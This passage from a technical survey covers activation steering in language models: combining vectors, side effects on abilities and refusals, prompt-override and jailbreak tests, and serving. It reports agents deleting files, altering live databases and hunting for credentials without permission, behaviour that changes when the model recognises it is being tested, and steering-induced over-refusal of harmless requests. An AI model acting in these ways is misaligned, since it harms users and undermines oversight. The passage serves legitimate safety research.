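The model answered 92% of GSM8K's word problems correctly without steering, 4% with the plain sum and 98% with GEMS. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by only 2.2%. The six-point gain on GSM8K may be chance, because there is no obvious reason for three vectors unrelated to mathematics to improve arithmetic. The changes were also small, since the original direction keeps a weight of 0.99 when the vectors have their reported weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. These scores show that the method did little damage, but the evidence that all three attitudes affected the text comes mainly from sample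 outputs. For example, adding the vectors one by one to a memo about a cancelled project first added personal responsibility and then made the style more clipped and factual.

Making similar vectors perpendicular also removes part of their intended effect. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.8, removing the first from the second leaves the second with a similarity of 0.6 to its original direction. With three vectors that each have a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the third drops to 0.54. The order therefore determines which behaviour is best preserved, and Deng leaves it as a setting to adjust. Perpendicular vectors can still change the policy in the same way, as the example with two numbers in h showed.

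### Gates that divide the work between tokens

Two vectors cannot interfere at a token where only one of them acts. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, gave each vector its own gate:

h ← h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

G₁ and G₂ are logistic gates. MAT-Steer trains the gates and vectors together so that steered activations from undesirable answers resemble activations from desirable ones. Training penalizes gates that open on text that is already acceptable, too many gates opening at once, and vectors that point in similar or opposite directions. After steering, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

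One example is the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A vector for helpfulness can make the model accept the premise, and one for avoiding bias can make it refuse to answer. The gates should apply the bias vector at "harmed" but not at words such as "the".

On multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, MAT-Steer's accuracy was about 3% higher on average than competing methods'. GPT-4 also scored written answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-Steer had the higher average score in 56% of comparisons with the best alternative steering method and in 72% of comparisons with Inference-Time Intervention, which treats all tokens alike. A method can have the higher average and still score lower on one of the five qualities. MAT-Steer is also somewhat less modular, because its vectors are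 trained together and adding an attribute may require retraining them.

### One controller for several behaviours

K-Steering replaces the separate vectors with a single classifier. Oozeer and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid tuning each vector separately, but they found that large steps could still degrade the text.

Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, keep one scoring function per behaviour and combine the functions. Each function f(h) is a small neural network, positive when the activation shows the behaviour, and its gradient gives the direction to move. They argue that a fixed sum fails because the first vector moves the activation to a place where the second no longer points the right way. To obtain both behaviours, their method instead follows the gradient of a smooth version of the lower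 score:

g(h) = −τ ln(exp(−f₁(h)/τ) + exp(−f₂(h)/τ))

The setting τ controls how closely g follows the lower of the two scores. If f₁ is 2, f₂ is 0 and τ is 1, the first behaviour gets 12% of the weight and the second 88%, so most of the push goes to the behaviour that is still missing.

The tests of combinations used multiple-choice questions and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The figures are the average percentage of answers matching the target behaviours. RED and BiPO are other methods that train their interventions.

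| Behaviours combined | Contrastive addition | RED | BiPO | Steering vector fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking and interest in science | 51.8 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 75.8 |
| Survival instinct and short-sightedness | 70.0 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Interest in science, survival instinct and short-sightedness | 69.8 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 78.4 |

Contrastive addition almost stopped working on the first pair. Its score for interest in science fell from 78.4% with one vector to 50.2% with two, close to the unsteered 48.2%. Its score for wealth-seeking fell to 53.2%, below the unsteered 59.4%. Steering vector fields kept more of both effects, but their scores also fell, from 96.2% to 74.2% for interest in science and from 86.8% to 77.2% for wealth-seeking. Their advantage over RED was at most 2.4 points, so the benefit may come as much from training the intervention as from the way they combine the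 scores.

### Trained tokens

Developers can also combine behaviours using input tokens instead of vectors added to the activations. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train an artificial input token for each behaviour while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then freeze those tokens and train another to mean "and", so that the model carries out the behaviours on either side of it together.

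In the researchers' tests, the tokens combined behaviours better than written instructions or the other steering methods did, with answers of similar quality. Adding written instructions to the tokens improved the results further. The "and" token also worked for behaviours and combinations that were not in its training data, and for larger models, training it on pairs was enough. The researchers used behaviours that a program can check, so it is unclear how well the method handles something like tone. As with an ordinary prompt, the developer also can't adjust the strength continuously or reverse a behaviour with a negative sign, as a vector allows.

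## Side effects on abilities and safeguards

A steering vector can change behaviours other than the one it is meant to control. For example, adding one to make a chatbot more agreeable may also change how often it refuses dangerous requests or how well it answers exam questions.

### Why one vector changes several behaviours

One cause is overlap between directions. Adding a small multiple α of the vector v changes a behaviour by about α qᵀv, where q is the direction in which that behaviour increases fastest, so the behaviour stays unchanged only if v is perpendicular to q. Subtracting two averages to get v doesn't ensure this, because the positive and negative examples usually differ in more than the target behaviour. If the cheerful examples are also longer and less cautious than the gloomy ones, the vector will also contain length and lack of caution.

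The other cause is that a fixed vector acts on every input, including inputs where the behaviour is irrelevant. For example, a vector for honesty also shifts the activations when the model multiplies two numbers or closes a bracket in a program.

Comparing two steering vectors does not show whether one will affect the other's behaviour, because the effect depends on the direction in which that behaviour increases fastest. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Behaviour A has the vector (1, 0) and increases fastest along (1, −1), while behaviour B has the vector (0, 1) and increases fastest along (1, 1). The two vectors are perpendicular, but adding a small amount of A's vector increases B, and adding a small amount of B's vector reduces A.

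| Vector added at strength 1 | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's vector, (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| B's vector, (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Each vector changes the behaviour it targets. Steering towards behaviour A also increases behaviour B, but steering towards B reduces A. The vectors are perpendicular, so we would expect no side effect in either direction based on their similarity.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found many pairs like this. The study steered Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion towards about 50 behaviours each, at strengths low enough to keep the text intact. Another language model scored every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range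 of strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random vectors.

Where two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

A single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variance in side effects. Safety-related behaviours were less uniform and differed considerably between the Gemma and Qwen families, so a safety result from one family may not hold for another.

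The study also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. Their size depended mostly on which behaviour was being measured, since some are easier to disturb than others. To predict the sign, the method estimates from ordinary text how a vector added at one layer affects a later one, then applies a linear classifier for the measured behaviour. It got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the larger side effects it flagged. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

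### Compliance with harmful requests

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how steering vectors built for traits other than refusal affect a model's refusals. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their nine contrastive vectors covered traits such as sycophancy, openness, short-sightedness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They added each vector at one layer, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

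The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers tested the requests both as written and with two simple jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. On the plain requests, steering typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, the effect of steering ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase.

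The table gives the average size of the change in percentage points, ignoring its direction, across all the vectors and strengths.

| Model | Plain requests | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
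| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

These averages are much lower than the extremes because they include low strengths and vectors with little effect. With jailbreaks, the larger Qwen models changed more than the smallest one, although they gave fewer harmful answers to begin with. There was no such trend with plain requests.

Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally increased harmful answers, as one might expect of traits that make a model more accommodating. The vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models safer, although this effect had no obvious connection to either trait. Reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects, so a developer who subtracts the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights to make a model less prejudiced may also weaken its refusals.

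A model can also give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more requests of every kind. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness, which made the models less safe, reduced those refusals. A safety test therefore needs to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

#### Overlap with the refusal direction

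Li and colleagues attribute these changes to the vectors' overlap with a refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Earlier research found that this direction controls refusal. With the first jailbreak, a vector's cosine similarity to this direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in safety effects in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest Qwen. On plain requests, it explained 61% to 92% in all six. Each figure is based on just nine vectors.

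To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector. This reduced the average safety change by 11% in the smallest Qwen and by 15% to 25% in the others. The overlap therefore seems to be one cause, but at least three quarters of the change remained. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. It is also possible that vectors similar to the refusal direction share some other property that has a larger effect.

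*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* contradicts the geometric explanation more directly, finding no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Model choice cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But they steered it at different layers, and one scored refusal mostly on ordinary and borderline prompts, while the other counted harmful answers to clearly harmful prompts. The safer conclusion for developers is that low similarity does not show that a vector is harmless, and that they have to test refusals with the vector switched on.

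### Calm vectors and destructive actions

A vector can have an effect contrary to what its label suggests, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, a report on its testing published in April 2026, describes experiments with emotion vectors. Anthropic built these vectors by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters feel a particular emotion. In Anthropic's earlier work on such vectors, adding one while a model read about a task shifted the model's preference for that task.

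The new experiments started from records of programming sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files it wasn't asked to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut each record off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there with a vector added.

| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
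|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The last row fits the labels, but many people would expect a relaxed agent to be more careful than a frustrated one. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which makes the risks more salient. In unsteered sessions, positive-emotion activations were also higher before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, while activations for negative emotions and rigour were lower.

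The researchers ran these tests on an earlier version of the model that was more prone to destructive actions, and they chose situations where it had already gone wrong. The results therefore don't show how often a calm vector would cause damage in ordinary use. They do show that it is risky to predict a vector's effects from its name. "Peaceful" describes the stories used to make the vector, which contain no information about how an agent should treat a user's files.

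Anthropic found a similar problem with a direction labelled "unsafe and risky code", taken from a sparse autoencoder. In one session, the model had searched for login credentials it was not given. Subtracting the direction made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced this searching, because the model often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other situations, adding the direction at moderate strength increased misconduct, but adding it at higher strength suppressed misconduct. Anthropic's explanation is that the direction represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect at higher strengths.

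Steering used only for research can also change safety behaviour. In an earlier version of the same model, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested to see whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. This modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The increase could have come from the model no longer recognising the tests or from other effects of the vectors.

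### Specific effects and general disturbance

When adding a vector changes a behaviour, any other vector of the same length might have done so too. The usual check is to compare it with random vectors of equal length. However, vectors of equal length can change the policy by different amounts, depending on the Fisher curvature.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore compare vectors that cause the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the target behaviour. For small pushes, a vector that causes a divergence κ changes the behaviour score by about

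√(2κ) × qᵀv / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, only the direction of v can make one vector more effective than another. The researchers set each vector's strength to give a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats over 16 tokens. They chose these strengths without looking at the behaviour scores, so they could not favour the vector they were testing.

The main test used 128 questions to measure the effect of a contrastive vector against sycophancy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. On average, the vector moved the gap between the scores of the two possible answers by 4.23 in the intended direction. The researchers compared this vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds.

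| Control | How it is built | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Vectors that beat the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction in activation space | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Main variation | A random mix of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled signs | The original example pairs, with positive and negative swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The purely random vectors, which contained no information about sycophancy, had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's. The real vector clearly beat the first two controls, but its advantage over the third did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

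The third control is harder to beat partly because shuffling may preserve the original direction. Suppose all 100 example pairs have the same activation difference, d. If the shuffle reverses 45 of them, the average is 0.1d, and scaling it up to the required KL divergence recovers the original vector. Real pairs are less uniform, but a quarter of the shuffled vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat it all had similarities above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities alongside the comparison result, and keep their original verdict that the vector did not pass.

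Controls more similar to the real vector had larger effects, and reversing the real vector gave an effect of −3.90. The real vector's effect therefore came from more than just disturbing the model. But vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 achieved 73% of that effect, so having a larger effect than random directions does not show that the developer has found the one direction for sycophancy. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

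The test also checks the questions on which a vector works worst. On at least seven of the 128 questions, the sycophancy vector moved the scores by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, and it was no better than the controls in this respect. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed this strict test in both Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for reducing toxicity passed only in DeepSeek. All three passes would become uncertain if the test's statistical assumptions were slightly wrong.

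#### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

A vector against sycophancy should make a model stick to the facts whether the user is right or wrong. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. They scored both Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways. The vector improved the score with mistaken users in all four results but lowered the score with correct users in three, which suggests that it partly made the model oppose the user. If they had tested only mistaken users, this side effect would have looked like an improvement.

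Human raters then judged the models' written answers. In DeepSeek, the vector raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points with mistaken users and did no clear harm with the others. In Qwen, the rise was less than 2 points and could be chance, even though Qwen had produced the only result in the scored tests that held up with both kinds of user. A vector's apparent side effects can therefore depend on whether researchers score fixed answers or read what the model writes.

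#### Better comparisons than a random vector

Random vectors can have noticeable effects at high strengths. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the OLMo model's score for the "social" category by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The vectors built for that category had much larger effects, in both directions. Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one would not have separated the effects specific to those vectors from effects that a random vector can also cause.

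*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes comparing a vector with one built the same way for a rival target, which is a stricter control than a random vector. A vector built from requests to reason by one ethical framework may contain a general response to being asked for moral reasoning. It could then score higher than a random vector, which lacks that response, without containing anything specific to the framework. A vector for a competing framework would share the response, so the difference between the two is better evidence of a specific effect. However, the rival vector may lower the target score by promoting its own framework, which would make the first vector look more specific than it is.

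### Abilities under weak and gated steering

Whether steering preserves a model's general abilities depends on which abilities researchers test. Li and colleagues tested three of their vectors at ±1.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They concluded that performance was virtually unchanged, with differences typically below 5%. In their results, however, the MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 51.1% in Llama and rose from 46.1% to 58.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

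Some of the stable scores are also poor evidence that the vectors left abilities intact. Gemma scored 22% on MMLU with every vector and with none. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, in every condition. This is surprising because the vectors changed the models' other behaviour, and it may mean that the test was insensitive to the steering or was run without it.

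In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) limited the steering strength to preserve the models' abilities. He tested contrastive vectors for seven behaviours on four Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each vector, he chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). He then fixed the setting and tested it on new questions.

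A setting passed if it still produced the intended behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three tests, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Of the settings with any steering, 37.5% passed at the 1-point limit, 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Moderate steering can often keep these abilities within a few points of normal, but at the 3- and 5-point limits about a quarter of the settings chosen to do so failed on new questions.

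Some settings may fail the 1-point limit because the tests are too small. If steering changes 10% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss is zero, but the uncertainty would still include a loss of more than a point, so the setting would fail.

Raj also measured how well the model solved GSM8K word problems and predicted encyclopaedia text, two abilities that had not been used to choose the steering strength. Steering could still damage abilities outside the three protected tests, and its effects on behaviour did not carry over consistently to open-ended answers.

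Gating can also limit the damage. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on larger models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. System prompts told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, and vectors for honesty or compassion counteracted these instructions. One method added the vector at every token, while two others acted only when an activation's projection along the vector fell on the wrong side of a boundary.

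All three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion while keeping the text coherent. But adding the vector everywhere lowered performance on MMLU, the conversation test MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, even at the strength the researchers had selected as best. This method also caused the most repetition in conversations of five to ten turns. The gated method that reflects an activation across the boundary preserved abilities best. The other gated method, which moves the activation to a fixed target, did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty.

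The exception arose because many tokens from ordinary prompts fell near Llama's honesty boundary or on the wrong side of it. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 3, and a neutral token lies at −0.1. Moving the token to the target takes a push of 3.1, while reflecting it across the boundary takes 0.2. For a clearly dishonest token at −2, the pushes are 5 and 4. The two methods therefore differ most on tokens near the boundary, which need the least steering.

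The gated methods also made the models more honest outside the situations used to build the vector. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the fixed target raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered another copy's score to 46.2%. The same vector, taken from the original model, raised that score to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection. On Llama, the fixed target improved honesty more but also reduced ability more, so a developer choosing between the two methods would need to test both honesty and ability.

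## Running these controls in a deployed system

An operator can change a deployed language model's behavior by writing a prompt, adding a steering vector, attaching a low-rank adapter or fine-tuning the whole model.

| Option | Access needed | Extra cost while running | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text sent to the model | More text to process | Leave it out of new conversations |
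| Steering vector | Activations during the forward pass | One addition per steered layer and token | Set α to zero |
| Low-rank adapter | Weights, or a service that trains and hosts adapters | Small matrix products, or none once merged into the weights | Detach it, or restore the original weights if merged |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights, or a provider's training service | None | Load the original model |

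Adding a vector requires control of the software that runs the model, so it is mainly an option for companies that build models or host open-weight ones. Customers of a hosted model can usually change only the text they send, though some providers also let them train a custom version.

### Prompts, vectors and adapters on AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well a method can make a model work a concept into its answers. For example, the model might have to follow an ordinary instruction while including terms related to apple trees. A language-model judge gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For each concept, the benchmark uses five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to test it.

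Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared prompts, vectors, LoRA and ReFT on Google's Gemma models in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained each intervention on 72 pairs of answers per concept, one with the concept and one without. Their training method, RePS, applies the vector at randomly chosen positive strengths and rewards it for making the answer with the concept more likely. It also removes the activation's positive component along the vector and rewards the answer without the concept. All the trained interventions below used RePS.

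| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Trained vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| ReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |

Prompts scored highest on the three larger models, and trained vectors came second. The plain contrastive vector, the easiest to build, scored far lower, so it is a poor substitute for a prompt on this task. The columns are not directly comparable because the two largest models had fewer concepts and could write longer answers. Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search for training settings might improve LoRA and ReFT, and they did not test full fine-tuning.

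Other results show how much these details matter. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a "shift adapter" scored 0.867, both well above the prompt's 0.731, although the two studies used different training settings. The shift adapter fell furthest behind on relevance to the instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), an activation-steering method trained to mimic a prompt's effect beat both prompting and LoRA on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. It expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller model.

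Prompts lose their advantage when a user tries to override them. Wu and colleagues also tested suppression, where the model has to avoid a concept. Without an attack, the prompt scored 1.258 on the 27-billion-parameter model and a vector with negative strength scored 1.031. They then had the user tell the model to ignore its instructions, using 20 concepts that resemble ordinary system-prompt rules. The prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while the vector scored 0.734. Larger models were easier to attack this way because they follow instructions better, including the instruction to disregard the prompt.

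A second attack filled the conversation with examples of the rule being broken. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the vector resisted this attack much better than a prompt placed before the user's message and about as well as one placed after it. However, the prompt placed after the message sometimes leaked into the answer.

The amount of computation seldom decides which control to use. AxBench-style prompts averaged 93 tokens in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which is little extra text for a modern model. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) cites a figure of about 666 trillion arithmetic operations to train one intervention for one concept, which a data-centre graphics processor could in principle do in seconds. An operator with many customers may still prefer vectors to adapters. A merged LoRA adapter adds no computation when the model runs, but Wu and colleagues note that merging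 is impractical when one server has to offer many adapters, and swapping them adds work.

### One fixed setting under changing conditions

AxBench chooses a new strength for every concept and tests it on similar instructions. In a deployed system, the strength has to work when users rephrase a question, assign the model a role or write in another language. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tests methods for this situation. It sets the strength once, using calibration questions, and keeps it fixed for everything else. A method then has to pass three "gates", all based on multiple-choice questions.

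| Gate | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Average probability of the target answer | At least 0.70 |
| Control | Rise in that probability | At least 0.15 |
| Control | Rise in accuracy | At least 0.05 |
| Control | Variance of the effect between questions | At most 0.020 |
| Ability | Loss of accuracy on general tests | At most 0.02 |
| Robustness | Target probability under the worst stress, divided by its normal value | At least 0.80 |

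The stress tests change the wording but keep the same question. Some add a role or rule that conflicts with the steering, and some replace the options A and B with 1 and 2. Others translate the question into Chinese or encode it in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. Another test builds the vector from only 5% to 15% of the usual examples.

The published gate results cover refusal on four models with two methods, contrastive addition and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). FaithSteer-BENCH implements ITI as a single direction from a trained classifier. The numbers are average probabilities of the target answer.

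| Model | Method | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | Contrastive | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | Ability |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | None |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | Contrastive | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | Ability |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.65 | None |
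| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Contrastive | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Ability |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.75 | None |
| Gemma, 7 billion | Contrastive | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 | Ability, robustness |
| Gemma, 7 billion | ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 | None |

None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. Both methods still raised Gemma's probability by more than the required 0.15, but it started so low that neither method brought it to 0.70. The Llama models' probabilities ended above 0.70 but rose by less than 0.15.

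The single pass for robustness is weaker than it looks. Base64 was the most damaging stress test in every row, bringing all the probabilities close to 0.5, which is chance for two answers. Gemma with contrastive addition kept the largest share of its normal score because that score was only 0.58. Models of this size may also be unable to decode the question, in which case the drop is poor evidence about the vector.

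Milder changes had mixed effects. Assigning a role raised the refusal score of contrastive addition on the larger Llama from 0.75 to 0.86, but lowered ITI's score on a hallucination dataset from 0.83 to 0.68 on the smaller Llama.

Contrastive addition preserved abilities much better than the competing methods. Averaged over eight target behaviours on the smaller Llama, it changed scores on each of the four general tests by at most 1 percentage point. ITI lowered reading comprehension by 9.6 points, and a method based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, lowered it by 20.4. The formal rule for choosing the strength uses only the effect on the target behaviour, so a weaker setting might have passed the ability gate.

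### Instructions and agent tasks

An agent can make a good first decision and still fail to complete its task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) therefore measures what happens after the decision, along with instruction following, reasoning and safety judgements. It reports scores but sets no pass mark. Cai, Hu and colleagues compared prompting with six steering methods on Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), although one of the six methods was available only for Gemma.

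The instruction-following vectors came from questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". The steered model saw only the question. For tool use, the model had to call a tool, ask for a missing detail or recognise that no suitable tool was available. A follow-up counted as successful only if the first decision was right and the model then made the correct call once it had the missing detail or tool. The multi-turn test used 600 conversations in which the tools actually ran.

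| Test | Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Qwen | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Instruction following | Llama | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| Instruction following | Gemma | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |
| Follow-up tool call | Qwen | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Follow-up tool call | Llama | 2.0% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Follow-up tool call | Gemma | 20.5% | 45.3% | 26.5% |
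| Multi-turn task | Qwen | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Multi-turn task | Llama | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Multi-turn task | Gemma | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

No steering method matched the prompt on the first two tests with any model. On multi-turn tasks, the best steering method beat the prompt with every model, but only by 6, 14 and 1 of the 600 conversations, and at least 89% of the conversations still failed. On Qwen, a test of first actions alone would have favoured a method based on principal components over the prompt, because it chose the right first action slightly more often (42.0% against 40.5%), but it completed far fewer follow-up calls (16.3% against 24.5%).

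Steering made answers lowercase fairly often, but it never made any model end an answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", which requires specific words in a specific place.

Fixed settings also transferred unevenly between sets of mathematics problems. On Qwen, all five methods raised accuracy on the set used to build the vectors, but none raised it on problems from the 2023 AMC competition. One method raised the score on another competition, the AIME, from 10.0% to 26.7%, but that is a change from three correct answers to eight out of 30.

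Cai and colleagues had less success shortening reasoning than Azizi and colleagues, who had steered models trained to think at length. In Cai and colleagues' test on Llama, the vector that shortened reasoning the most reduced its length by 22.8%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt reduced the length by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

Steering was more competitive at judging whether an agent's next command was safe. The best steering method beat the prompt by 1.4 percentage points on Qwen and 2.3 on Gemma, but trailed it by 5.0 on Llama. This test measures whether a model recognises a dangerous command, and a model that recognises one may still run it.

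The comparison leaves out vectors trained to produce the desired text, such as those from RePS, which did much better than contrastive vectors on AxBench. The comparison is still strong evidence against assuming that a vector built from recorded activations can replace a prompt in an agent, at least in models of this size.

### Where the addition happens on a server

Large models do not fit on one graphics processor, so operators split them across several. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors, and only the processors that hold the chosen layer have to add the vector. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer. The processors sum their partial results, which gives each a full copy of the residual stream, and each must then add the same vector to its copy. If four processors instead each added αv to their partial results before the sum, the activation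 would receive 4αv.

Common serving software does not offer activation steering by default. Ko and Chen (2026), of IBM Research, write that vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, gives too little access to a model's internal states for steering, and they published a plug-in that adds it. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in released through a UK government software account, also adds steering and supports both ways of dividing a model.

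A server also processes many users' requests together, and each may need a different vector or none. With *vLLM-Lens*, a request can include its own vector, which the plug-in sends to the processors. The engine keeps a list of where each request's tokens begin in the combined batch, and the plug-in uses it to add each vector only to the tokens of its own request. Suppose a batch contains five tokens from Ana, one from Ben and three from Chloe, so the boundaries are 0, 5, 6 and 9, and Ben's request has no vector. The plug-in adds Ana's vector at positions 0 to 4 and Chloe's at positions 6 to 8, and leaves position 5 unchanged.

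In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how much adding vectors slows a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. They used vectors of zeros, which require the same additions but leave the text unchanged. The table gives the loss in tokens generated per second.

| Steering | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens |
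|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 4% | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 6% | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 9% | 19% | 23% | 34% |

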